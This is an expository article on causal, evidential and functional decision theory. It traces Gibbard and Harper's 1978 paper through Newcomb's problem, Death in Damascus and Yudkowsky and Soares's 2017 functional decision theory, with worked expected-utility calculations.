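# Gibbard and Harper's causal decision theory and the challenge from functional decision theory

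## Newcomb's problem and the two kinds of expected utility, 1969 to 1978

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will lead to. According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses by what her acts would cause. According to the older rival view, evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act helps cause it. The two views nearly always lead to the same choice, but they differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause.

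*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, circulated in 1976 and was published in 1978. It is one of the founding papers of causal decision theory (CDT), and it contains a formula for CDT and a case, Death in Damascus, in which CDT's advice seems to undermine itself. In 2017 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein used both to argue for a third view, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent picks the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

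### Newcomb's boxes

An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. Her utility for an outcome is a number measuring how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. Evidentialists and causalists agree that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, but disagree over which probabilities to use as weights.

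Calculating expected utility from an agent's credence in each state of the world, regardless of what she does, gives the wrong answer when her act affects which state is likely. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who can study for an exam or have fun. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off having had fun, so not studying dominates studying. That is a bad argument for not studying, because studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not, and values a pass without fun at 1, a fail without fun at −8, a pass with fun at 5 and a fail with fun at −2. If each outcome is weighted by its probability given the act, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. Richard Jeffrey had already used this weighting in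 his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, and it is the core of EDT.

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in 1960 in which many people think the repair goes wrong, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor, whom she believes to be right 99 percent of the time, put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing and left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. She knows all this and cares only about the money.

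| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates, as not studying did. But the student could change her chances, while nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Yet nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million, and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand.

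### How the paper came about

When Nozick discussed the case, he had only Jeffrey's kind of expected utility to work with. Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language and logic, proposed another kind in a letter written in 1972 and published in 1981. His version weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals. In this debate, a counterfactual is a proposition of the form "if I were to do A, O would happen", usually written A □→ O.

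Harper described the origin of the joint paper much later, in his chapter of *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, a volume of essays on Gibbard's work. In spring 1975 Gibbard was staying with Harper and his wife during a conference on decision theory. At a talk by Jeffrey, Harper brought up a theorem about conditionals by the philosopher David Lewis, and Anatol Rapoport offered to rearrange the schedule to fit in a session on it. Harper went home and told Gibbard, and after a long discussion they had a draft for a joint presentation, which they then developed into a paper for the proceedings. Harper wrote that Gibbard "deserves far more of the credit for that paper than I do."

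Lewis's theorem shows that, trivial cases aside, no conditional can have a probability that always equals the probability of its "then" part given its "if" part. So an agent's credence that O would happen if she did A can differ from her credence in O given that she does A. Using one credence or the other gives two kinds of expected utility.

Others were developing causal theories at about the same time. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* lists the founders as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Jordan Howard Sobel and, a generation later, James Joyce. Stalnaker's formula is in effect the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

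### V and U

Gibbard and Harper called the two quantities V-utility and U-utility. Each is a sum over the possible outcomes O of an act A:

V(A) = sum of P(O | A) × value of O

U(A) = sum of P(A □→ O) × value of O

P(O | A) is the agent's credence in O on the supposition that she in fact does A. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how much good she expects the act to do. An evidentialist maximizes V and a causalist maximizes U.

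For Newcomb's problem, with value measured in dollars, V is:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing can have the higher V even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. By the threshold in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), it does when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right 50.1 percent of the time meets that condition.

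For U, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Since her choice cannot alter the contents, p is also her credence that she would get the million if she were to take one box, and her credence that she would get $1,001,000 if she were to take both. So:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever p is. The predictor's reliability has dropped out.

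All this depends on how she reads the counterfactual. Gibbard and Harper held the past fixed, so that supposing a different act changes only the act and its effects. This excludes what philosophers call backtracking, which would let her reason that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would be there. Harold Noonan points out in *Two-boxing is irrational* that, on Gibbard and Harper's reading, an agent who is in fact going to take both boxes must count "if I were to take one box I would get a million" as false, even if the predictor never errs. Noonan doubts that ordinary English is so strict, since a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep can perfectly well say that if he had got up at six he would have gone to bed at ten. But Noonan allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the stricter meaning, since they need it only to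 define U.

### Where the two quantities agree

Gibbard and Harper also proved a lemma that locates the difference between V and U:

P(A □→ O | A) = P(O | A)

The proof needs a standard picture of counterfactuals, on which A □→ O is true at a possible world when O holds at the closest world where A holds, "closest" meaning most similar overall. It also needs the assumption that each world is closest to itself. Take any world where the agent really does A. The closest A-world to it is that same world, so A □→ O is true there just when O is. Among the worlds where she does A, then, the counterfactual and its outcome are true in exactly the same places, and the rest is arithmetic:

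P(A □→ O | A) = P((A □→ O) and A) / P(A) = P(O and A) / P(A) = P(O | A)

V can therefore be rewritten as the sum of P(A □→ O | A) × value of O, which differs from U only in the "given A". So V and U agree whenever learning that she will do A would not change the agent's credence in any A □→ O. This is presumably true of the student, whose decision to study is no new evidence about whether she would pass if she studied. In Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about the counterfactuals. Suppose the agent starts undecided, with even odds on what she will do and hence on the box being full. Her credence that she would get a million by taking one box is then 0.5, and U uses this number. V uses the credence she would have after learning that she will take one box, which is 0.99.

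In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco shows that a causalist becomes an evidentialist without meaning to if she weighs an act by the credences in counterfactuals that she will have once she has acted. By the lemma, the sum she then computes is V. Fusco also shows that the same thing happens in Lewis's version of CDT, in which the counterfactuals concern the chances of outcomes. Using the later credences is tempting because the agent will know more by then, so a causalist who wants to keep two-boxing has to reject their use and explain why the extra evidence does not count.

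### King Solomon

Newcomb's predictor is unrealistic, and intuitions about the problem are divided. Gibbard and Harper's case against EDT relies on a more ordinary example. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, which would be unjust. He has learned that kings are either charismatic or not, and that an adult cannot change which he is. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom face a successful revolt. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often lose their thrones, but the revolts are caused by their ignoble bearing, not their injustice. Solomon does not know which type he is.

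Some invented figures show the split. Let keeping the throne be worth 10 to Solomon and the woman 1, and let the probability of revolt be 0.8 given that he sends for her and 0.2 given that he abstains. Then V(send) = 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and V(abstain) = 0.8 × 10 = 8. An evidentialist Solomon abstains, and does so to avoid a sign of trouble, since abstaining will not make him any more charismatic or any safer. For U, let r be his credence that a revolt is coming. It would come, or not, whatever he did, so U(send) = 1 + (1 − r) × 10 and U(abstain) = (1 − r) × 10, a difference of 1 in favor of sending. (Solomon's conscience is outside the sum. The example concerns only what serves the desires he has.)

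Gibbard and Harper thought it clearly irrational to give up something one wants merely to avoid bad news, and many others have agreed. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out an earlier alternative to CDT, keeps the causal answer for Solomon but rejects it for Newcomb's problem. The smoking lesion, a later and better-known example, has the same structure as Solomon's case. Some evidentialists, including Ellery Eells, have replied that EDT, correctly applied, does not imply that Solomon should abstain. If charisma affects what a king does through his desires, then a Solomon who can already feel his desire already has the bad news, and acting on the desire gives him no further evidence. This reply works for a king with that much insight into himself, but it leaves open what to say about a king whose act still gives him new evidence, which is how Gibbard and Harper described Solomon.

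### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers can reply that they are the ones who get the million. Gibbard and Harper answered that the two-boxer never had a chance to win it. Her opaque box was already empty when she chose, so taking only that box would have left her with nothing. A one-boxer whose opaque box was full gave up $1,000, because she could have taken both boxes and had $1,001,000.

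Gibbard and Harper changed the story so that the agent learns what is in the opaque box before she decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. They wanted to show that getting rich in such a problem does not prove a choice rational. The predictor has still filled the box only if he foresaw that she would leave the thousand. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so V and U are equal. If the box is full, both are $1,001,000 for taking the thousand and $1,000,000 for leaving it. If it is empty, both are $1,000 for taking it and nothing for leaving it. Evidentialists and causalists therefore both take the thousand, and the predictor has generally left their box empty. The few people who find a million are those who would leave the thousand even after seeing what is in the box. They act irrationally by either theory, but they are far richer than people who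 follow either one. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded."

This reply is strong against an evidentialist, because the argument from riches also counts against her own choice in the second story. It doesn't work against someone who would leave the thousand even when the million is visible, a position Yudkowsky and Soares took in 2017.

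Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, puts the causalist's reply in terms of opportunity. In Wells's example, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to one-box and green-eyed people to two-box, the one-boxers will be rich, but nobody would infer that they chose well. On Wells's account, Newcomb's predictor likewise gives better opportunities to people with a certain kind of brain. The parallel is not exact, because eye color has nothing to do with how a person reasons, whereas the predictor rewards the disposition whose rationality is in dispute. A one-boxer may think this difference is what matters.

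Lewis was less confident than Gibbard and Harper that both sides could accept their moral. He imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million if and only if he foresees the choice with the lower V. If one-boxing has the lower V, then it is strong evidence of the million, which gives it the higher V. The same contradiction follows if two-boxing has the lower V. If the two tie, neither is irrational, so he never leaves the million, but then two-boxing has the higher V by $1,000 and they don't tie. Since every case is contradictory, an evidentialist cannot expect, at the time of choice, that the choice she regards as irrational will be the one that pays. She can still consistently think that the two-boxers' poverty counts against them, and they can consistently deny it. Lewis, a two-boxer, called it a standoff, and Adam Bales has since defended the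 same verdict in *Richness and rationality*.

Lewis's proof does not cover the story in which the agent sees the box's contents before choosing, because she expects nothing further from the box when she chooses. Lewis did not discuss the story in this connection, and it may be a better argument against evidentialists than he allowed.

Wells thinks causalists can win the argument, not just tie. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor predicts whether she will pay for the box. He turns a light on if the box holds the check and he predicts she will take it for free, and turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he predicts she will pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on or off. She can look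 at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying means a sure gain of $3,000, because it proves that the box holds the check, while taking the box free gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average, and taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000. An evidentialist who looked at the light would therefore pay for the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she spends the $2,000 to stay ignorant, takes the box free and ends up losing $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box free either way and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined what the box held, so worse opportunities do not explain the evidentialist's losses.

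Noonan, on the other side, asks what a two-boxer could be trying to achieve. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she expects to find $1,000, and she must accept that she will get more if she takes only one. Her only remaining aim is to get more than she would have got by one-boxing. Noonan holds that a counterfactual aim like this can justify an act only if it gives rise to a plain aim that the act also serves. For example, wanting to outdo a rival who would have made a million gives rise to the plain aim of making more than a million. Two-boxing serves no such plain aim. A causalist will reject Noonan's principle, and it is hard to see why she should not, since she thinks choosing well just is choosing an act because it leaves one better off than the alternative would have.

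### Counterfactuals and causes

Critics have also objected to the formula itself. Daniel Hunter and Reed Richter argued in 1978 that Gibbard and Harper had assigned the wrong truth-values and probabilities to some of the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem, and that U therefore fails to represent rational choice. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or give up the account of CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

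Part of the difficulty is that U works only if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and chance may leave no such fact. Gallow's example is a ticket that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and both get credence zero. The U-utility of buying the ticket is then zero, even though the buyer is certain to lose at least $99. To fix this, Lewis had the counterfactuals specify the chance of each outcome, and Sobel and Joyce loosened the requirement further.

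In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, Schwarz describes a stranger fault. It is raining, and a man who hates wet walks has a credence of 1/5 that he will go out. He sorts the possibilities into rain and no rain, but describes "no rain" as "either it is dry, or I walk if and only if I do not actually walk". The added clause can never be true as it stands, so the description still picks out the same state. But inside a counterfactual, "actually" still refers to the real world, so whenever he in fact stays at home, the clause would be true if he walked. His credence that the "no rain" state would hold if he walked is therefore at least 4/5. If a dry walk is worth 5 and a wet one −5, walking has a U-utility of at least 3 and staying in has at most 1, so a U-maximizer goes out in the rain.

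Brian Hedden concluded in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that the two were never rivals, because the formula Hedden prefers is U. Lewis's formula averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and it gives the same values as U when each hypothesis settles which outcome each act would have. Even Skyrms, who wanted to keep unanalyzed counterfactuals out of his theory, accepted Gibbard and Harper's formula once he had supplied his own analysis of them. He stipulated that they hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences, whether or not English conditionals always behave that way. Without a restriction of this sort, U can lead an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who uses backtracking counterfactuals in the formula calculates an expected value of $990,000 for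 one box and $11,000 for two.

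## Death in Damascus and decisions that undermine themselves, 1978 to 2014

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can decide without knowing how likely the million is, because two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever she thinks is in the opaque box. Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which the better act does depend on how likely the agent thinks such a state is and, worse, he changes that estimate just by deciding.

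### The appointment book

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard, who contributed the example, had heard the story from his mother as a child. Somerset Maugham told a version in his play *Sheppey*, and John O'Hara quoted that version at the front of his 1934 novel *Appointment in Samarra*. *Death in Damascus*, a web page about the example, notes that the case appears in the published paper but not in the draft available free online.

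Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book. Death fills it in weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in at the appointed time. The man knows all this, and that he has an appointment tomorrow. He would take being in either city, Damascus or Aleppo, as strong evidence that the book lists that city.

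Let q be his credence that the book says Damascus, and let his life be worth 1,000 to him. Then:

U(stay) = (1 − q) × 1,000

U(leave) = q × 1,000

The entry is already in the book and he cannot alter it, so q is the same in both lines. Neither act dominates the other. If he expects to stay, he is nearly sure that the entry is Damascus. With q at 0.99, staying has a U-utility of 10 and leaving has 990, so he should ride to Aleppo. But once he has settled on Aleppo, he is nearly sure that the entry is Aleppo. q is then 0.01, the two utilities swap, and he should stay. Leaning towards either city is evidence that the other would be better, which philosophers call decision instability.

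An evidentialist does not have this problem. His chance of surviving is 1 percent given either act, so both have a V-utility of 10 and he may stay or leave.

Gibbard and Harper's explanation was that a person who decides what to do has in effect learned what he will do. Like any other news, this can change his credences and therefore the U-utilities of his options. By their lemma, the U-utility of the act he has decided on becomes equal to its V-utility. The lemma does not cover the acts he has rejected, so they concluded that the two theories still differ for someone who knows what he will do. When the man has decided to stay, staying has a U-utility and a V-utility of 10, but leaving has a V-utility of 10 and a U-utility of 990, which makes him want to change his mind.

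### Ratifiability and the coin

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that one has decided on it. Jeffrey introduced this test into evidential decision theory, where it favors two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has decided on one box is nearly sure the million is there and can see that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more. Someone who has decided on both boxes sees no reason to switch. In the Death in Damascus case, going to either city fails the test.

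Harper pointed out that a fair coin changes this. Suppose the man will go to Aleppo on heads and stay on tails, and that Death can foresee the decision to toss but not the result. The man then learns nothing about the book from knowing that he will toss, and no alternative looks better. A coin biased towards Damascus would not work, because Damascus would be the more likely entry and Aleppo the better choice. Game theory gives the same answer. If the man and Death are playing a zero-sum game, the only equilibrium is for each to pick a city with even chances, and neither would then gain by finding out the other's plan.

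In 1992 Gibbard published doubts about this solution. His example was a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. The higher the chance of smoking a person gives herself, the more likely it is that she has the gene. At some intermediate chance, smoking and abstaining offer her equal prospects. A gamble with exactly that chance is ratifiable, but only because it ties with simply smoking and simply abstaining when she expects to gamble that way. Likewise, in Death in Damascus, a man committed to the coin has no reason to prefer it to riding straight to Aleppo. Gibbard thought it a "strange requirement" that someone who finds two acts equally promising must choose one particular mixture of them, though he admitted that he had no fully satisfactory theory to offer instead. *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986) had already argued that an act can be the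 rational choice in a Death in Damascus case without being ratifiable.

### The Psychopath Button

Because of the symmetry between the cities, few people feel strongly that the man should go to one rather than the other. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan described unstable cases in which people do have a firm opinion, and it is not the causalist's. (Reed Richter had come up with similar cases in the 1980s.)

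Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would far rather live among psychopaths than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. At the moment his credence that he is a psychopath is 5 percent. Pressing cannot make him one, so he uses that figure:

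U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

By this calculation he should press. But if he would be 90 percent sure after pressing that he was a psychopath, the V-utility of pressing is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80. Egan claimed that nearly everyone judges it irrational for Paul to press, and he faulted CDT for holding fixed the agent's initial views about what causes what.

Requiring Paul's act to be ratifiable would not help, since neither act is. If he decides to leave the button alone, he remains confident that he is sane, and pressing looks better. Egan once thought that ratifiability might solve such problems, but an example of Anil Gupta's changed his mind. In it, Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. People who smoke either one tend to be people who would do better smoking the other and worst abstaining, while those who abstain are best off abstaining. Abstaining is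 therefore the only ratifiable act, but it would be absurd for someone inclined to smoke one or the other to abstain for that reason. Harper replies that a suitable gamble between cigars and cigarettes is also ratifiable, and clearly better than abstaining.

Some philosophers deny that the button adds anything to the case against CDT. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. Bales (2020) argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, in roughly Michael Bratman's sense.

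### Judging an act by what one would believe afterwards

Egan's complaint suggests repairing CDT so that Paul evaluates pressing using the causal beliefs he would have once he had pressed. But Fusco showed that this method turns a causalist into an evidentialist. The causalist would then take one box in Newcomb's problem, where Egan agreed with causalists about taking both. In a 2022 chapter, Fusco adds that Egan's considered position was only that CDT is wrong, not that this repair is right.

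The same chapter shows that the complaint can cost a causalist money. A woman can post a bomb to a tyrant. The result is worth 1,000 to her if the bomb reaches him and −1,000 if it goes to a wrong address, and doing nothing is worth 0. She puts the chance that she would get the address wrong at 10 percent, so posting the bomb has a U-utility of 800 and she posts it. But she knows that people who post bombs often have a condition that makes them miswrite addresses, and having posted hers, she puts the chance of a mistake at 75 percent. Leaving the parcel in the mail is now worth −500, so when someone offers to intercept it for 100, she accepts. She ends up 100 worse off than if she had done nothing, and if she knew the offer was coming, she could have foreseen this loss before she posted the bomb.

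Fusco nevertheless defends CDT by comparing acting to sending a message to one's later self. A messenger has a good record because she normally sends only what she has reason to believe. If she knowingly sends a message that goes against her evidence, her later self should not give it much weight. A causalist can therefore deny that the beliefs she would have after acting are better than those she has now. This defence is hard to apply to Paul, though, if pressing really is a symptom of psychopathy in people who press for his reasons.

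In his reply to Fusco, Gibbard located Egan's mistake elsewhere. He held that an agent who compares two acts must use the same credences for both, and that the repair breaks this rule because it evaluates pressing on one body of evidence and refraining on another. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins whether the agent uses the credences she has beforehand, those she would have if she took both boxes or those she would have if she took one, as long as she uses the same credences throughout. For Paul, the result depends on which credences he uses. Pressing wins by 5 to 0 on his present credences but loses by −80 to 0 on those he would have after pressing. Gibbard's rule excludes the repair but does not determine which credences Paul should use.

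### Deliberating to a standstill

One answer is that Paul should not act on his present credences because he has not finished deliberating. As Schwarz states the case, Paul is highly confident that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press, so he must also be confident that he will not press. If he then concludes that pressing is the better act, and believes that he does what he thinks best, he has new evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

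Brian Skyrms had developed a model of this kind of thinking in 1990, and Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and James Joyce in 2012 applied it to unstable decisions. Levinstein and Soares (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give figures for a version of the story in which the man values his life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and Death is a perfect predictor. The man begins with a credence of 0.9 that he will stay, and so with a credence of 0.9 that Death will be in Damascus:

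U(stay) = 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

U(flee) = 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Since fleeing looks better, he becomes more confident that he will flee. But that makes him more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, so he has to recalculate both utilities. If p is his credence that he will stay, he has no reason to keep adjusting it when (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000 − 1. This gives p = 0.5005. His credence that he will flee is then 0.4995, and each act is worth $499.50.

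How fast he gets there depends on how he adjusts. Under one rule, he multiplies his credence in each act by that act's utility and divides by the average utility he expects. If his credence in staying starts at 0.9, it falls to about 0.5003 after one round and is about 0.5005 after the next. If he instead became certain each time that he would do whatever looked better, he would switch between the two cities forever.

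In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proved that for problems of this type nearly any sensible way of adjusting credences works. He assumed that there are two acts and two relevant states of the world, that each act looks better when the agent is very confident of doing the other, and that the acts tie at exactly one credence. He also assumed that deliberation is smooth and continuous, and that how fast a credence changes depends only on its present value. The agent's credence in the act that looks better must always rise, and must stay the same when the acts tie. Under these assumptions, an agent who is not certain at the start what she will do always ends up at the tie. To see why, let y be her present credence in one of the acts minus the credence at which the acts tie. Then y falls whenever it is positive and rises whenever it is negative, so y² keeps shrinking unless it is already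 zero.

If she deliberates in separate steps, she can overshoot the tie and get stuck moving back and forth across it. Skyrms showed that she will still settle if she notices the cycle and takes smaller steps after each round. He did not claim that this result holds for other types of problems.

Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about what follows when deliberation stops. Arntzenius tentatively held that decision theory evaluates only the agent's credences about what she will do, not the act itself. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory ought to guide action. Joyce holds that the agent should act on the utilities she has reached, since by then she has used all the free information about what her acts would cause. (He compares someone who acts on the first calculation to a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at the one she has face down.) The acts are then equally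 good, so she may simply pick one, which means the man may go to either city.

This also means that Paul may press the button. With the figures above, pressing and refraining both have an expected utility of 0 once his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 10 percent, and Joyce would then let him do either. Joyce gives little weight to the intuition that pressing is irrational, because psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in evaluating acts and often persist in them after reflection. Harper suspects that moral qualms about killing affect people's judgments of these cases even when they are told to ignore them. An agent who presses will immediately regret it, but Joyce answers that the regret would rest on a belief that the decision itself produced, and that the agent does not fully trust this belief before deciding.

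### Dicing with Death

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant offers to let the man choose his destination by a coin toss for $1. Death may have foreseen whether he would accept, but the toss is truly random, so even Death cannot predict it. There is no fare to Aleppo this time. The table gives the value of each option, with the coin's value averaged over heads and tails.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
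|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |
| Pay for the coin | $499 | $499 |

If the man chooses a city himself and Death is a perfect predictor, his chance of survival is zero. If he pays for the coin, his chance is one half. An evidentialist therefore values the coin at $499 and either city at $0, and so pays for the coin.

A causalist would not buy the coin. Schwarz, in a blog post on the case, considers a man who is completely undecided and so thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. He is 50 percent confident that he would survive if he stayed, and likewise if he went. Leaning toward one city would not make the coin worth buying either, as Lu's general proof in *On Dicing with Death* shows. The U-utilities of the two cities always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499 whatever the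 man believes. A causalist would refuse the coin however low its price, and Ahmed called this "absurd advice".

Lu, who defends CDT, thinks the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict people so well but not a coin, and that once it has one, it is no longer clear that the man should pay. Some explanations seem easy to give, though. For example, Death might know exactly how the man's brain works, while the merchant's device depends on a quantum event. Harper mentions that such devices now exist.

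Joyce defended the causalist's refusal to pay for the coin. The man is certain that whichever city he chooses, going there will kill him. He is equally certain that the other city would save him, but he cannot tell which city that is until he chooses. At the end of deliberation, he has a credence of one half that he would survive if he went to Damascus, and the same credence for Aleppo and for the coin. The coin therefore gives him no better chance than he already has, so he has no reason to pay for it.

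Joyce thinks a causalist should sometimes accept such an offer. Suppose the man will have to choose between the cities later, but can pay now to have a coin decide for him. If the predictor foresaw that the man would pay, the predictor rolled a die to decide where to send his assassins. Joyce says the man should pay in this case. "Face the choice and go to Damascus" is not yet an option for him, because his later choice is a consequence of what he does now. So a causalist will pay in advance for a coin that he would refuse to buy once he had to choose. That may be consistent, but it will not reassure anyone who already thought the refusal absurd.

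These arguments led Harper, who had long defended ratifiability as a constraint on rational choice, to consider giving it up. He still had reservations, one of which rests on Sona Ghosh's computer calculation for another of Egan's cases, about an assassin. Joyce had given three equations relating the utilities of shooting, refraining and gambling between them to the agent's credences about which she would choose. Ghosh found that in the only solution the agent was certain she would gamble, even though the three acts tied. The calculation should not carry much weight, because a gamble's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the acts it mixes. The equation for gambling therefore follows from the other two, and the three together cannot single out one answer. Ghosh also reported that changing the thirteenth decimal place of one coefficient produced a solution in which the agent was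 certain she would not gamble.

Harper's other reservation, which does not depend on any calculation, was that he would still be unwilling to pick either city if the predictor were perfect. In his reply to Harper at the end of the volume, Gibbard said that he was "baffled about what to say about decision instability" and did not try to settle the matter.

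## Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, 2017

Gibbard and Harper had the agent hold the past fixed, including the prediction, when she asks what would happen if she took one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, kept a version of the 1978 formula but rejected that instruction. They argued that if the predictor is good at working out how she decides, it makes no sense for her to imagine deciding differently while the prediction stays the same.

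Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization in Berkeley, California, which supported the research. Their theory builds on Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. They acknowledged similar ideas in the work of Wei Dai and Gary Drescher and of the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier.

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her twin, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason exactly alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causalist defects, because she cannot affect her twin's choice and defecting earns her $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent asks which choice their shared reasoning should lead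 to. Cooperation would earn them $1,000,000 each and defection only $1,000, so she cooperates.

### One formula, three kinds of "if"

Yudkowsky and Soares adapted their definition of expected utility from Gibbard and Harper:

EU(a) = sum of P(a ↪ o) × value of o

The hooked arrow means "if I do a, o happens", but leaves open what kind of "if" this is. Each of the three theories fills the gap differently:

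EDT: maximize E(value | act = a)

CDT: maximize E(value | do(act = a))

FDT: maximize E(value | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value. An evidentialist conditions on the act, which gives V, while a causalist intervenes on it, as "do" indicates. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this operation for diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To intervene on a variable, one sets its value, follows the arrows forward to recalculate its effects and leaves everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the opaque box, so the intervention does not change the probability that the box is full.

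An FDT agent instead intervenes on the output of her decision function, the fixed rule that takes her credences P, her diagram G and her observations x, and returns an act. G includes a variable for this output, with arrows running both to her act and to any accurate prediction of it, so setting the variable to "one box" changes both.

These extra arrows represent a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. The calculators don't need a common cause, since aliens who discovered arithmetic independently could have built one of them. If both calculators are also pink, their colors are merely correlated, because buying a green one in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky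 and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

### One-boxing and smoking

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, like a second calculator working on the same sum. If the function's output is "one box", the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be full, and if the output is "both boxes", it is 99 percent likely to be empty. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These equal the V-utilities, but the FDT agent calculates them without treating her act as evidence.

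An agent who follows functional decision theory and has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem does not switch to taking both, even though she is now nearly sure that the million is there. To imagine taking both, she has to imagine her decision function having that output, and in that case the opaque box is probably empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with noticing that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases like Solomon's. They use the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In this story, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the simplest model, people smoke if and only if they have the lesion. Smoking then corresponds to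 two-boxing, refraining to one-boxing, and death to an empty box. All the earlier figures carry over, so V favors refraining and U favors smoking.

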